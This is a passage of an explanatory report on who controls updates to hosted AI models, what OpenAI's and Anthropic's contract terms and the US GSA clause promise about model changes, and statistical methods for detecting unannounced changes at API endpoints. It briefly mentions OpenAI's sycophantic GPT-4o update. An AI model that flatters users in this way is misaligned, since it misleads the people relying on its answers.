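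### The case for leaving control with the provider

Customers could not practically share the residual rights over one model. If 1,000 customers could each veto updates, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting, fewer than 1 in 20,000 updates would pass. OpenAI could not have replaced the sycophantic GPT-4o within days in April 2025 under such a rule. Providers could instead run a separate version for each customer, but that would tie up many more chips than the old models they already retire to save capacity.

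The provider can also recognize that attacks on different customers are related. If someone tries the same trick on twenty companies' agents, the provider can change a classifier once and protect all twenty, including those that never noticed the attack.

Hart gives a further reason in the second half of his coal example, where the power plant buys the mine. The mine's manager then needs the new owner's permission to carry out an idea for running it better, and the owner can demand part of the gain, so the manager has less reason to look for ideas. Under the theory, control should therefore go to the party whose effort matters more, counting only effort that is hard to specify in a contract. For a model that thousands of companies share, that party is almost certainly the provider. Hart and Moore add that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner, which supports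 leaving the weights and the serving software with the same company.

Safety training shows how much customers can gain from sharing a provider's work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a provider that trains a model on *n* safety examples and customers that each add *k* of their own, which fit their business better. Each customer's model then behaves as if it had been trained on *k* + (*n* + 1)^ρ well-fitting examples. If ρ is 0.5, a million of the provider's examples are worth about 1,000 of a customer's own, but they help every customer. If all examples cost the same, it is therefore cheaper for the provider to collect the million than for each customer to collect another 1,000 when more than 1,000 customers benefit.

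Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest less than would be best for the market, because it can't charge fees equal to the full value of the improvement. His analysis covers everyday errors, such as unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks.

A provider that agreed to maintain a special version of a model for one customer would face a hold-up problem of its own. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a supplier that spends $8,000 adapting equipment for a single buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Afterwards the buyer can offer $1,000, and the supplier will accept because losing $7,000 is better than losing $8,000. A provider asked to keep an old snapshot running for one bank could reasonably want to be paid in advance.

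### The deployer that the average leaves out

Even a provider that wants the best for its customers as a group can harm some of them badly. Suppose an update makes the service worth 2 more to each of 990 customers and 60 less to each of the other 10. The gains total 1,980 and the losses total 600, so the average customer is 1.38 better off. The provider's tests will probably show an improvement, and releasing the update is defensible. But if the insurer is among the ten, it loses its entire profit on the agent.

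The provider may never find out. In the earlier example, the insurer would leave only if it lost more than 70, so none of the ten cancels and the provider's revenue doesn't fall. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) makes the related point that monitoring a supplier does little good if switching costs prevent the customer from acting on what it finds. The supplier then has less reason to fix the problem.

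In principle the 990 could compensate the ten and still be better off, but nobody arranges such payments, and the provider doesn't know who the ten are. The provider could help them without knowing who they are by keeping the old version available for a fixed period, so that they could keep using it while they repair their agents. This would take up some of the provider's capacity, but the 990 could still have the update immediately.

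A right of this kind divides control according to the reason for a change. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a similar division in the dispute over whether websites may block AI agents that act for their users. Using Grossman and Hart's approach, it finds that letting websites block any agent discourages investment in agents, while an unlimited right to use agents leaves others to bear some of the security risks. Its compromise is to let websites refuse only agents that fail published requirements.

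Applied to models, this would let a provider act at once against a security threat but require notice for a change that only saves money or improves average performance. Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate their argument but don't measure a real market, and their solution depends on requirements that both sides can verify. Verification would be difficult here because the provider usually holds most of the evidence about whether a change was urgent.

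## What contracts promise about model changes

The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic don't distinguish between urgent security changes to a model and changes that only save money. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but an insurer that signs up online gets the standard ones.

### What the standard terms allow

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with OpenAI's services agreement, published in May 2025. OpenAI has since updated its agreement, but the customer's exit right had the same wording in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

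| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to change the service | OpenAI may update it periodically | The terms don't mention or limit changes to models |
| Notice of a change | Email if an update materially reduces functionality, with no minimum time in advance | None for models; 30 days for new contract terms, or none if the law has changed |
| Promise about quality | The service matches its documentation in all material respects | None; the customer takes the service "as is" |
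| Suspension | If the law requires it, the customer breaks the rules or there is a security emergency | On similar grounds, and also if serving the customer would become materially more expensive or one of Anthropic's own suppliers cuts it off |
| Customer's way out | 30 days' notice, if OpenAI has sent the email about reduced functionality | At any time |
| Most the provider would owe for a bad change | The customer's payments over the past 12 months, with no limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | The customer's fees over the past 12 months |

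The exit right in OpenAI's agreement depends largely on OpenAI's own judgement, because the insurer can use it only after receiving the email. The word "functionality" also describes a feature that OpenAI removes better than it describes the way a model decides cases. If the claims agent began refusing carpet claims it used to pay, OpenAI could reply that the model still reads documents and calls tools as before. After the email arrives, the insurer has five business days to decide whether to leave, which allows very little testing.

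Leaving could also be expensive. Suppose the insurer has promised to spend €120,000 over a year in return for a discount, and has spent €30,000 when the email arrives. Under OpenAI's agreement, the remaining €90,000 falls due as soon as the agreement ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". The insurer could argue that a harmful update counts as cause, but OpenAI could answer that the agreement allows updates.

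Anthropic's customers can end their contracts at any time, and Anthropic can end them for any reason with 30 days' notice, half the minimum it promises before retiring a model. Anthropic can also stop serving a customer immediately if the law forbids the service, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026, and it is not liable for the consequences of a suspension. OpenAI needs a reason to end its agreement early, such as unpaid fees, a serious breach that the customer doesn't fix, the customer's insolvency, or a likely intellectual-property claim against the service that OpenAI can't practicably avoid. This makes an OpenAI customer's contract more secure, but it hardly gives the customer more control over the model.

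Even if the insurer can prove a breach, the liability caps limit what it can recover. Suppose it pays the provider €10,000 a year, and a change in the model leads the agent to pay 200 claims of €340 that it should have refused. The insurer loses €68,000 but can recover at most €10,000. Both contracts exclude lost profits, and Anthropic's also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service. Both make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's answers suit the customer's purpose. OpenAI's *Service Terms* add that users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should not rely primarily or solely on its output when making decisions about patients.

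The liability caps are harsh but not unreasonable. A provider may earn a few cents from a claim worth €340, and it doesn't know which answers trigger payments. If it had to cover every customer's losses, it would have to charge all of them an insurance premium. The insurer is better placed to limit the damage, because it can restrict how much its agent can pay.

### Whether retirement dates are binding

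OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although it promised on its *Deprecations* page to give six months for generally available models. A customer could hold OpenAI to six months only if that page is part of the contract.

Anthropic's minimum of 60 days' notice before it retires a model is probably not part of its contract with customers. The commercial terms list the documents that belong to the contract, including the usage policy, the service-specific terms and the page of model prices, but not the page of retirement dates. Anthropic could therefore probably change the minimum without amending the contract.

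OpenAI's customers have a better argument, because OpenAI warrants that the service will match its documentation and publishes its *Deprecations* page among the API documents. If that page counts as documentation, shutting a model down early would breach the warranty. But OpenAI can revise its documentation, and the page includes exceptions for safety and compliance. Customers may never learn whether such arguments succeed, because both companies' contracts send disputes to arbitration, where decisions are usually private.

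An insurer with any bargaining power can avoid a dispute over model changes by naming the model snapshot and the snapshot's earliest retirement date in its order.

### Why uptime guarantees don't help

Cloud companies often guarantee that a service will be available for a certain share of the time, and give customers a credit if it isn't. A guarantee of 99.9 percent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

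The guarantee protects the insurer if the model doesn't respond, but not if it responds promptly with different answers. If an update lowers the share of borderline claims that the agent approves from 73 to 50 percent, every request still gets a reply, so the provider has fully met its guarantee. A refusal from one of Fable 5's classifiers is also returned as a successful response, so a simple count of failed requests would miss it. The guarantee can even work against the insurer when a model is retired, because it gives a provider that wants to avoid paying credits a reason to reroute requests to an untested model instead of returning an error.

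Providers guarantee uptime partly because it is easy to measure and means the same thing to every customer. But a change in a model's behaviour, such as shorter answers, may please one customer and break another's software, so the insurer has to supply its own standard for what counts as a harmful change.

### Defining a material change

Contracts commonly attach rights to a "material" change and leave the word undefined. That suits the provider, which can honestly say that a small update wasn't material because its own tests improved. A definition for the claims agent could instead use 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes the insurer knows. The insurer runs them once when it signs the contract and keeps the results as a reference. The clause might then read:

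> A change on the provider's side is material if the agent fails two successive runs of the test claims with the insurer's prompt, tools and settings unchanged. The agent fails a run if it wrongly decides more than 20 claims that it decided correctly in the reference run, or if it gives no usable answer on more than 5 claims.

The first threshold counts negative flips. The replacement model in the earlier example was more accurate than the old one but produced 40 negative flips, so it would count as a material change. A clause that only prohibited a drop in accuracy would allow it.

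The definition allows up to 20 negative flips because some occur by chance. In the earlier example with 50 close claims, the unchanged model would produce about a dozen per run, and more than 20 in fewer than 1 run in 100. An insurer that tested every week would still get a false alarm about once every three years on average, so the definition requires a second run.

The second threshold covers refusals, as well as answers the payment software can't read. The clause applies no matter which layer changed, because the insurer usually can't find out.

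The definition has gaps. If only 10 of the 1,000 test claims involve malware, the agent could get all 10 wrong without reaching the threshold. Rare but important kinds of claim therefore need a larger test set and their own threshold. The test claims will go out of date as prices and policies change. The provider also has to trust a test that the insurer designed and ran, though an independent tester with a copy of the claims could repeat it if the two companies disagree.

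A provider with thousands of customers can't let each of them use a private test to put it in breach of contract. It is more likely to agree to such a test if a material change gives the insurer only the right to keep the old version for a while or end the contract.

### The US government's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, has written some of these rights into a contract clause, 552.239-7001. GSA published two drafts of the clause in 2026 and issued the final text at the end of September.

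The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered the replacement of models already in use. Before withdrawing the old model, a contractor had to use "reasonable effort" to give the agency access to both models for at least 30 days if the new version was major, or 15 days if it was minor. A contractor could therefore try, fail and still comply, although *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, a law firm's summary (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026), described this as a plain duty. The draft also didn't define "major" or "minor", and it let an agency and a contractor rewrite the whole paragraph for a particular order.

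The June revision kept the period of access to both models, the government's right to run its own tests, and a duty to report harmful changes within seven days of identifying them. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), GSA narrowed the clause to large language models but tightened the notice rules. Contractors would have had to give 30 days' warning of any planned material change, including a change of model, and report emergency changes immediately. They would also have had to pass duties on to the developers and operators behind them through four separate sets of terms.

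Industry objected to the breadth of these requirements. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, complained that the June draft departed from normal commercial practice and that it was ambiguous about when the clause applied, which depended on whether a language model "processed" government data. PSC (2026), a trade group, considered the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. That objection is convincing, because a company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no dealings with the contractor that uses it. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also worried that the clause might exclude open-source AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Much of the dispute concerned other parts of the clause, such as its demand for "unbiased" models and its limits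 on refusals.

The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an exception to its own purchasing regulations that stays in force until GSA cancels it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that officials may also add it to existing contracts. The clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

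*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the 30-day and 15-day periods and the words "reasonable efforts" remained. The seven-day report also remained. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, welcomed many of the improvements but still saw parts that could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

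If a buyer as large as the US government settled for a promise of reasonable efforts, an insurer is unlikely to get an absolute guarantee, but it can copy the structure of the government's terms.

### Clauses worth negotiating

A clause requiring advance notice is easy to ask for but also easy to get wrong. GSA's seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies a harmful change, so the agency may hear about the change long after it took effect, or never if nobody identifies it. OpenAI didn't announce its sycophantic GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The insurer should therefore ask for notice of every planned change to the layers it depends on, whatever effect the provider expects. The clause should exempt urgent security fixes but require an explanation immediately afterwards. The drawback of such broad notice is that an insurer that receives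 forty notices a month may stop reading them. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* raised a similar concern about the March draft, warning that small contractors that build on frequently updated platforms might struggle to keep up with its notices.

Parallel running lets an insurer that has received notice of a model change send the same claims to both versions and compare the decisions. Zava advises buyers to agree on when the period starts and exactly which service they can call during it. Thirty days may still be too short, since many of the companies in VentureBeat's October survey needed more than a month of engineering to swap a model. A longer period ties up the provider's chips for longer, so the provider may want a fee.

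An acceptance test lets the insurer reject a replacement model that fails on the insurer's own claims. The test has to run on the system that will handle real claims, including its classifiers and routing, because a demonstration of the bare model could miss a harmful change in those layers. The final GSA clause lets agencies do this with their own automated tests and requires contractors to make their best efforts to supply the necessary tools. The insurer also needs testing tools that will stay available. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard to close on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic planned to retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer that used the dashboard to compare replacements for that model would have had to rebuild its tests at the same time.

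Rejecting a replacement doesn't keep the old model alive. Unless the contract also extends the old model's life, the insurer can only leave.

A useful exit clause therefore cancels the rest of any minimum commitment, refunds advance payments and keeps the service running while the insurer switches providers. It should also let the insurer take its records. Both GSA drafts required contractors to let agencies export their data, including conversation histories, in open formats that another system could read. If a provider would accept such a term, it would help with the encrypted reasoning that ties long-running agents to one provider.

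An insurer that can leave its contract without a penalty still has to pay to move. Under GSA's final clause, if the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor must pay some of the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25 percent of the value of the affected order. In the earlier example, the insurer paid the provider €20,000 and needed €40,000 to move, so it would recover at most €5,000 under such a clause.

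Logs help the insurer prove that something changed. Under the final GSA clause, contractors must supply a summary of the agent's intermediate steps, the documents it retrieved and the model the system chose for each task. This applies only as far as the system performs and records those functions. Zava notes that the summary isn't presented as an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. An insurer could ask for less and still gain a lot, starting with the exact model version in every response and a dated list of changes to the classifiers and serving software, though the provider would write that list itself.

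Incident notice clauses have a similar weakness. Contractors must tell the government about a material violation of the GSA clause within 72 hours, but such a deadline can't help while the provider is still looking for the fault. In 2025 Anthropic took up to five weeks to publicly acknowledge its first routing fault.

### Buying through a vendor

An insurer that buys finished claims software usually has a contract with the vendor but not with the model provider. The provider owes its duties to the vendor, and the insurer generally can't enforce them. The earlier discussion of exit rights and liability then applies to the vendor, which has its own reasons for accepting or challenging a change.

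The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which requires the vendor to impose the insurer's terms on its own suppliers. It works only if those suppliers agree. The March GSA draft made contractors responsible for their model providers' compliance, and Letson and colleagues predicted that those providers might be unwilling or unable to change their standard terms. GSA's final clause requires contractors only to use their best efforts to vet subcontractors, and its duties apply only to companies that handle government data.

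GSA also accepted that a vendor can't control a retirement date set by someone else. When a third party withdraws a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of learning about it and make its best efforts to supply the successor as soon as it becomes available. Under the same rule, if Anthropic gives the vendor 60 days' notice, the insurer could be left with about 53. Zava recommends asking for the provider's original notice and the vendor's migration plan.

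A vendor can accept more liability to its customers than the provider accepts to it, but the vendor must then cover the difference. Suppose it serves 50 insurers, pays the provider €500,000 a year and accepts liability of €50,000 to each insurer. A single bad update could cost the vendor €2.5 million, of which it could recover at most €500,000 under its contract with the provider. The insurer should check whether the vendor could pay the rest.

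A customer who buys through a cloud platform or reseller may still have a contract with the model provider. Anthropic's terms for customers on Google's Vertex platform (Anthropic, 2024) and on Amazon Bedrock (Anthropic, 2024) were both agreements directly between Anthropic and the customer. Buying through a reseller may even make the terms more stable. In a version of its terms for sales through Carahsoft, which resells software to governments, Anthropic attaches its service-specific terms to the order as they stand when the order starts. An insurer should check which company signed each document before deciding whom to ask for better terms.

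### What the law adds

Most legal protection against one-sided changes covers consumers. Business customers may also have some, depending on which country's law governs the contract.

| Law | Whom it protects | Effect on one-sided changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Contract Terms Directive, 1993 | Consumers only | A standard term that lets the supplier alter the service without a valid reason may be unfair, and then doesn't bind the consumer |
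| EU Digital Content Directive, 2019 | Consumers only | The contract must give a valid reason for changes beyond what is needed to keep the service working as agreed; the consumer can usually leave free of charge if the harm is more than minor |
| EU Data Act, 2023 | Businesses | Unfair terms about access to data and its use don't bind a business that had to accept them |
| Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, England | Businesses | A supplier can't rely on its standard terms to deliver something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, unless the term is reasonable |
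| German Civil Code | Consumers and businesses | A standard term that lets the supplier change the promised service can be void if it is unreasonable for the customer |

The Data Act might help the insurer recover conversations that a provider has stored, but it doesn't give the insurer a right to an old set of weights.

The English rule fits model changes much better. If a vendor sells an insurer an agent for assessing household claims and then replaces its model with one that can't read invoices, the insurer could argue that the service is substantially different from what it reasonably expected. It would be harder to apply the rule to small shifts in the agent's judgement, and the court would also consider whether the insurer could have negotiated the terms.

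The English and German rules largely don't apply to Anthropic's terms, because customers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area contract with an Irish company under Irish law. Businesses are generally free to agree to that. Ireland's Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 requires suppliers to work with due skill and care, but a contract between businesses can exclude this duty. Anthropic disclaims all warranties that a statute would otherwise imply.

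Anthropic's customers elsewhere come under California law, under which every contract includes a duty of good faith. That duty is weak where the contract expressly permits what the other side did. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), a landlord ended a lease when the tenant asked to sublet, in order to profit from higher rents. The state's Supreme Court found no breach because the lease gave the landlord that right. An American insurer would therefore struggle to challenge a suspension if Anthropic's terms list the reason for it. It might have a little more room to challenge a change to the model, because the terms don't mention such changes.

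A German insurer that buys its claims software from a German vendor, on the vendor's standard terms and under German law, may be better protected than one that buys directly from Anthropic. If the model gets worse, the insurer can make a claim against the vendor under that law, although the vendor can't restore the old model.

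## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

An insurer can use its rights against a vendor or provider only if it knows that the model has changed. If nobody announces the change, the insurer has to infer it from the model's answers.

The provider's own labels are of limited help in detecting a change. OpenAI's older API returns a code called system_fingerprint with each answer, which should identify the configuration that produced it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by repeatedly sending one prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names. Even pinned snapshots returned many different codes. The steadiest, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37, and the April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what a new code means, and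 many may reflect routine maintenance, so an insurer could waste a lot of time investigating them. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

### The question as a hypothesis test

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a statistical test. Let *P*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the model gave answer *y* to prompt *x* when the insurer tested it, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) the probability that it does so today. The null hypothesis is that *P* and *Q* are the same for every prompt. The insurer can't observe *P* or *Q* directly, so it compares samples of answers from both periods and calculates the p-value, which is how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if nothing had changed. The insurer raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold it chose beforehand, such as 0.001, which is also the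 test's false-alarm rate.

The simpler test of asking the same question twice is unreliable because sampling makes the answers differ even if the model is the same. Setting the temperature to zero should remove that randomness, but small differences remain. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the calculation. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several API services with sampling switched off. The answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

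Average scores have the opposite weakness, because they hardly change. When Cai and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 8 bits, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 78.2 to 77.8 percent. A tester would need about 250,000 questions per version to detect a gap that small four times out of five, if each version got separate random questions. Asking the model what it is doesn't work either. The models Cai and colleagues tried could usually name their family and developer, but couldn't reliably state their size or whether they had been compressed.

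### The probabilities of a single token

Some APIs return the logarithms of the model's 5 to 20 highest probabilities for the next token along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers, so a single request yields several precise measurements.

The test sends the prompt "x", asks for one token, and repeats this ten times in each period. It then averages the log probability of each token. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the test gives it the lowest value on that list. The test statistic is

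*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* before and after, and *n* is the number of tokens seen. If the averages of three tokens moved by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, *S* would be 0.06.

A permutation test shows whether 0.06 is unusual. It pools the twenty readings, splits them at random into two groups of ten, recomputes *S*, and repeats this many times. If only one random split in 1,000 gives an *S* of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.001. The test works without a theory of how the readings should vary, which is useful because nobody outside the provider has one.

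In laboratory tests, this method could detect a model that had received a single extra step of training. But only 164 (23 percent) of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's API didn't return them in March 2025.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's text output. The method is to find prompts on which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are almost exactly tied. If the gap between the scores is *d*, and no other token comes close, the model picks the first token with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)), where *T* is the temperature. With a gap of zero, it picks each token half the time. If an update widens the gap to 0.1,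 the first token's share rises only to 52.5 percent at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995 percent at 0.01. At low temperatures, then, even a tiny change in the weights can move the model from picking each token equally often to almost always picking the same one. On a prompt where one token was already well ahead, the same update would not visibly change the output.

The method sends random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get different answers. It found at least one such prompt on 78 percent of the 131 endpoints searched. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Later checks need only three new answers per prompt.

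The test statistic is the total variation distance, averaged over the five prompts. For each prompt, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each answer. If the reference answers split 26 to 24 between two answers and all three new responses give the second, the distance is ½(|0.52 − 0| + |0.48 − 1|) = 0.52.

This method works poorly with GPT-6 Astra and the newest version of Anthropic's API because neither lets customers set the temperature, and the test is most sensitive at low temperatures.

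### Comparing many answers

Older methods compare large numbers of ordinary answers. Gao and colleagues used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. For each pair of answers, their version counts the positions where both have the same token. It adds the average count for pairs within the first sample to the average for pairs within the second, then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one answer from each. Suppose the two samples come from different periods, and answers match at 12 positions on average within each sample but at 9 between samples. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas an unchanged model would give a result close to zero.

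"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" compared 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 with the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the published weights, and some differed more than a different model would have.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reduces each text to simple features such as its word count. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40 percent of the insurer's letters used to have fewer than 100 words and 55 percent do now, the gap at that point is 0.15. With 11,000 letters in each period, a gap of about 0.02 would be statistically significant, but with 100 in each, the gap would have to be about 0.19.

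This method is expensive because it needs so much text. For one model, 11,000 texts came to about 3 million tokens, which would cost roughly $30 at GPT-6 Sol's price. An insurer could instead use letters that its agent writes anyway, but then unusual claims after a storm could be mistaken for a change of model. Dima and colleagues tested mainly OpenAI models that have since been retired, though counting words should work on any model.

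In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use much shorter answers. They repeatedly ask a model to pick one item from a list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which items they pick most often. Suppose a model chose 7 in 600 of 1,000 reference answers but in only 20 of 50 new ones. A chi-squared test, which compares these counts with those expected if both sets came from the same model, gives a p-value of about 0.005. The method combines the p-values from five such prompts so that one very small value can dominate, even if the other prompts reveal nothing. It worked on current closed models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

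*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents' tool choices. The test offers the model several tools that do the same job under different names, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. The statistic is the sum of the squared differences between how often the model picked each tool before and how often it does now. This also works when an API returns the tool call but no text.

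The table shows what each method costs and how well it detected changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Source | Requests per check | Cost | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 10 | About $1.40 a year for hourly checks ($0.14 for one request an hour) | AUC 0.915 on small changes |
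| Nearly tied prompts | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 15 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC 0.90 on small changes |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Under $1 per check | Median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models |
| Word count | Dima and colleagues | 11,000 | About $30 per check | 97% detection when another model wrote 3% of the texts |
| Choices from a list | Miao and colleagues | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per check | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models |
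| Choices of tools | Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | Under $1 per check | Detected all 630 swaps between 36 models |

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because the last two methods were tested on complete swaps of one model for another, which are much easier to detect than a slight update. On the small changes used for the first row, the maximum mean discrepancy had an AUC of only 0.670. Those changes were made to open models with at most 8 billion parameters, because researchers can alter and inspect them freely. Nobody outside the providers can test in the same way whether these methods detect small changes to GPT-6 or Claude.

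The insurer cannot run some tests. *DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based uniformity test, which compares the API's tokens with the probabilities from a reference copy of the model on the tester's own machines. The insurer has no such copy of a closed model.

The choice of reference also depends on whom the insurer suspects. To check a reseller, it can compare the reseller's answers with those from the original provider. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.8 percent of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check, including some where a much smaller model answered requests for GPT-5. If the original provider changes its own model, the only reference is a record of earlier answers, which the insurer has to start collecting before the change.

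### A field study of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 because one-token requests cost little. They collected over 1.7 million responses and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

Each hour they compared two successive blocks of 24 readings and flagged a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. A shift of 1.0 in log probability means a token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. A threshold this high would probably have missed the single training steps that the method detected in the laboratory, so the 37 are mostly large changes.

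| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

On average, an endpoint changed about once every 14 months. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower.

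In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. The company that serves such a model chooses the precision, the software and the chips, even though anyone can download a fixed copy of the model. The three suspected changes to closed models included one to xAI's Grok 4 and one to GPT-4o on Azure.

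The study detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where its average rate would have predicted about six in the time observed. This is some evidence that OpenAI changed these endpoints less often than average. But the low counts for closed models also depend on which endpoints the study could monitor, and it could include only those that returned log probabilities. The method could not detect Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025, which fell within the same months. On 24 September OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests on that route.

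The threshold of 12 standard deviations may also have caused some changes to be missed, because a shift has to be larger to reach it when an endpoint's readings already vary a lot. Ristea and Mavroudis collected many codes from OpenAI's pinned snapshots, which suggests that requests for one model may reach many different configurations.

The later study of nearly tied prompts has a similar gap. It checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The researchers chose cheap endpoints to limit costs, which excluded most of the models a bank would use. They also could not test two endpoints on Amazon's platform because it hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

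The hosting company Together AI had announced one of the eight changes, a redirect from an old Mistral model to a newer and larger one, in its public changelog. A customer that didn't read the changelog would have noticed only that the answers were different.

### False alarms

Suppose the insurer uses five nearly tied prompts, and an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers to each. Three new answers to one prompt will all agree a quarter of the time. If the insurer raises an alarm only when this happens on all five prompts, an unchanged model will trigger a false alarm in about 0.1 percent of checks (1 in 1,024).

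With a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per test, an hourly test produces about nine false alarms a year for each endpoint (8,760 × 0.001). If real changes are as frequent as in the 2025 field study and the test catches all of them, only about one alarm in eleven is real. After investigating so many false alarms, staff may check a real one less carefully.

Checking once a day would reduce false alarms to about one every three years, but a fault could then go unnoticed for most of a day. The insurer could also wait for two alarms in a row, which would produce a false alarm about once a century if the checks were independent. They aren't fully independent, though, because heavy traffic at the provider can affect several hours of readings.

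*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead accumulates evidence over repeated checks. It uses e-values, numbers that average at most 1 while the model is unchanged and tend to be larger after a change. In the simplest version, the insurer multiplies the e-values from all the checks together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1,000. If the model never changes, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the test runs. If the product is 1 when the model changes and doubles with each later check, ten checks are enough to raise the alarm.

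The drawback is a slower response to small changes. Leshin and colleagues ran a model on their own server, checked it hourly with 800 short requests, and then altered it. Their system detected a new model version, different serving software and lower precision at the next check. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, detection took 18 checks. In the earlier claims example, that change would raise the approval rate for borderline claims from 81 to 84 percent.

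Good statistical tests don't help much if the service is always changing. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored one of Moonshot's Kimi models at several hosting companies. Moonshot's own endpoint stayed stable, but nearly every check at DeepInfra detected a change. Those alarms were statistically correct, but a customer could hardly have acted on each one.

### What an alarm leaves open

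An alarm doesn't show whether the change matters. On one Chutes endpoint in the field study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text. That change might not have affected any claims decisions.

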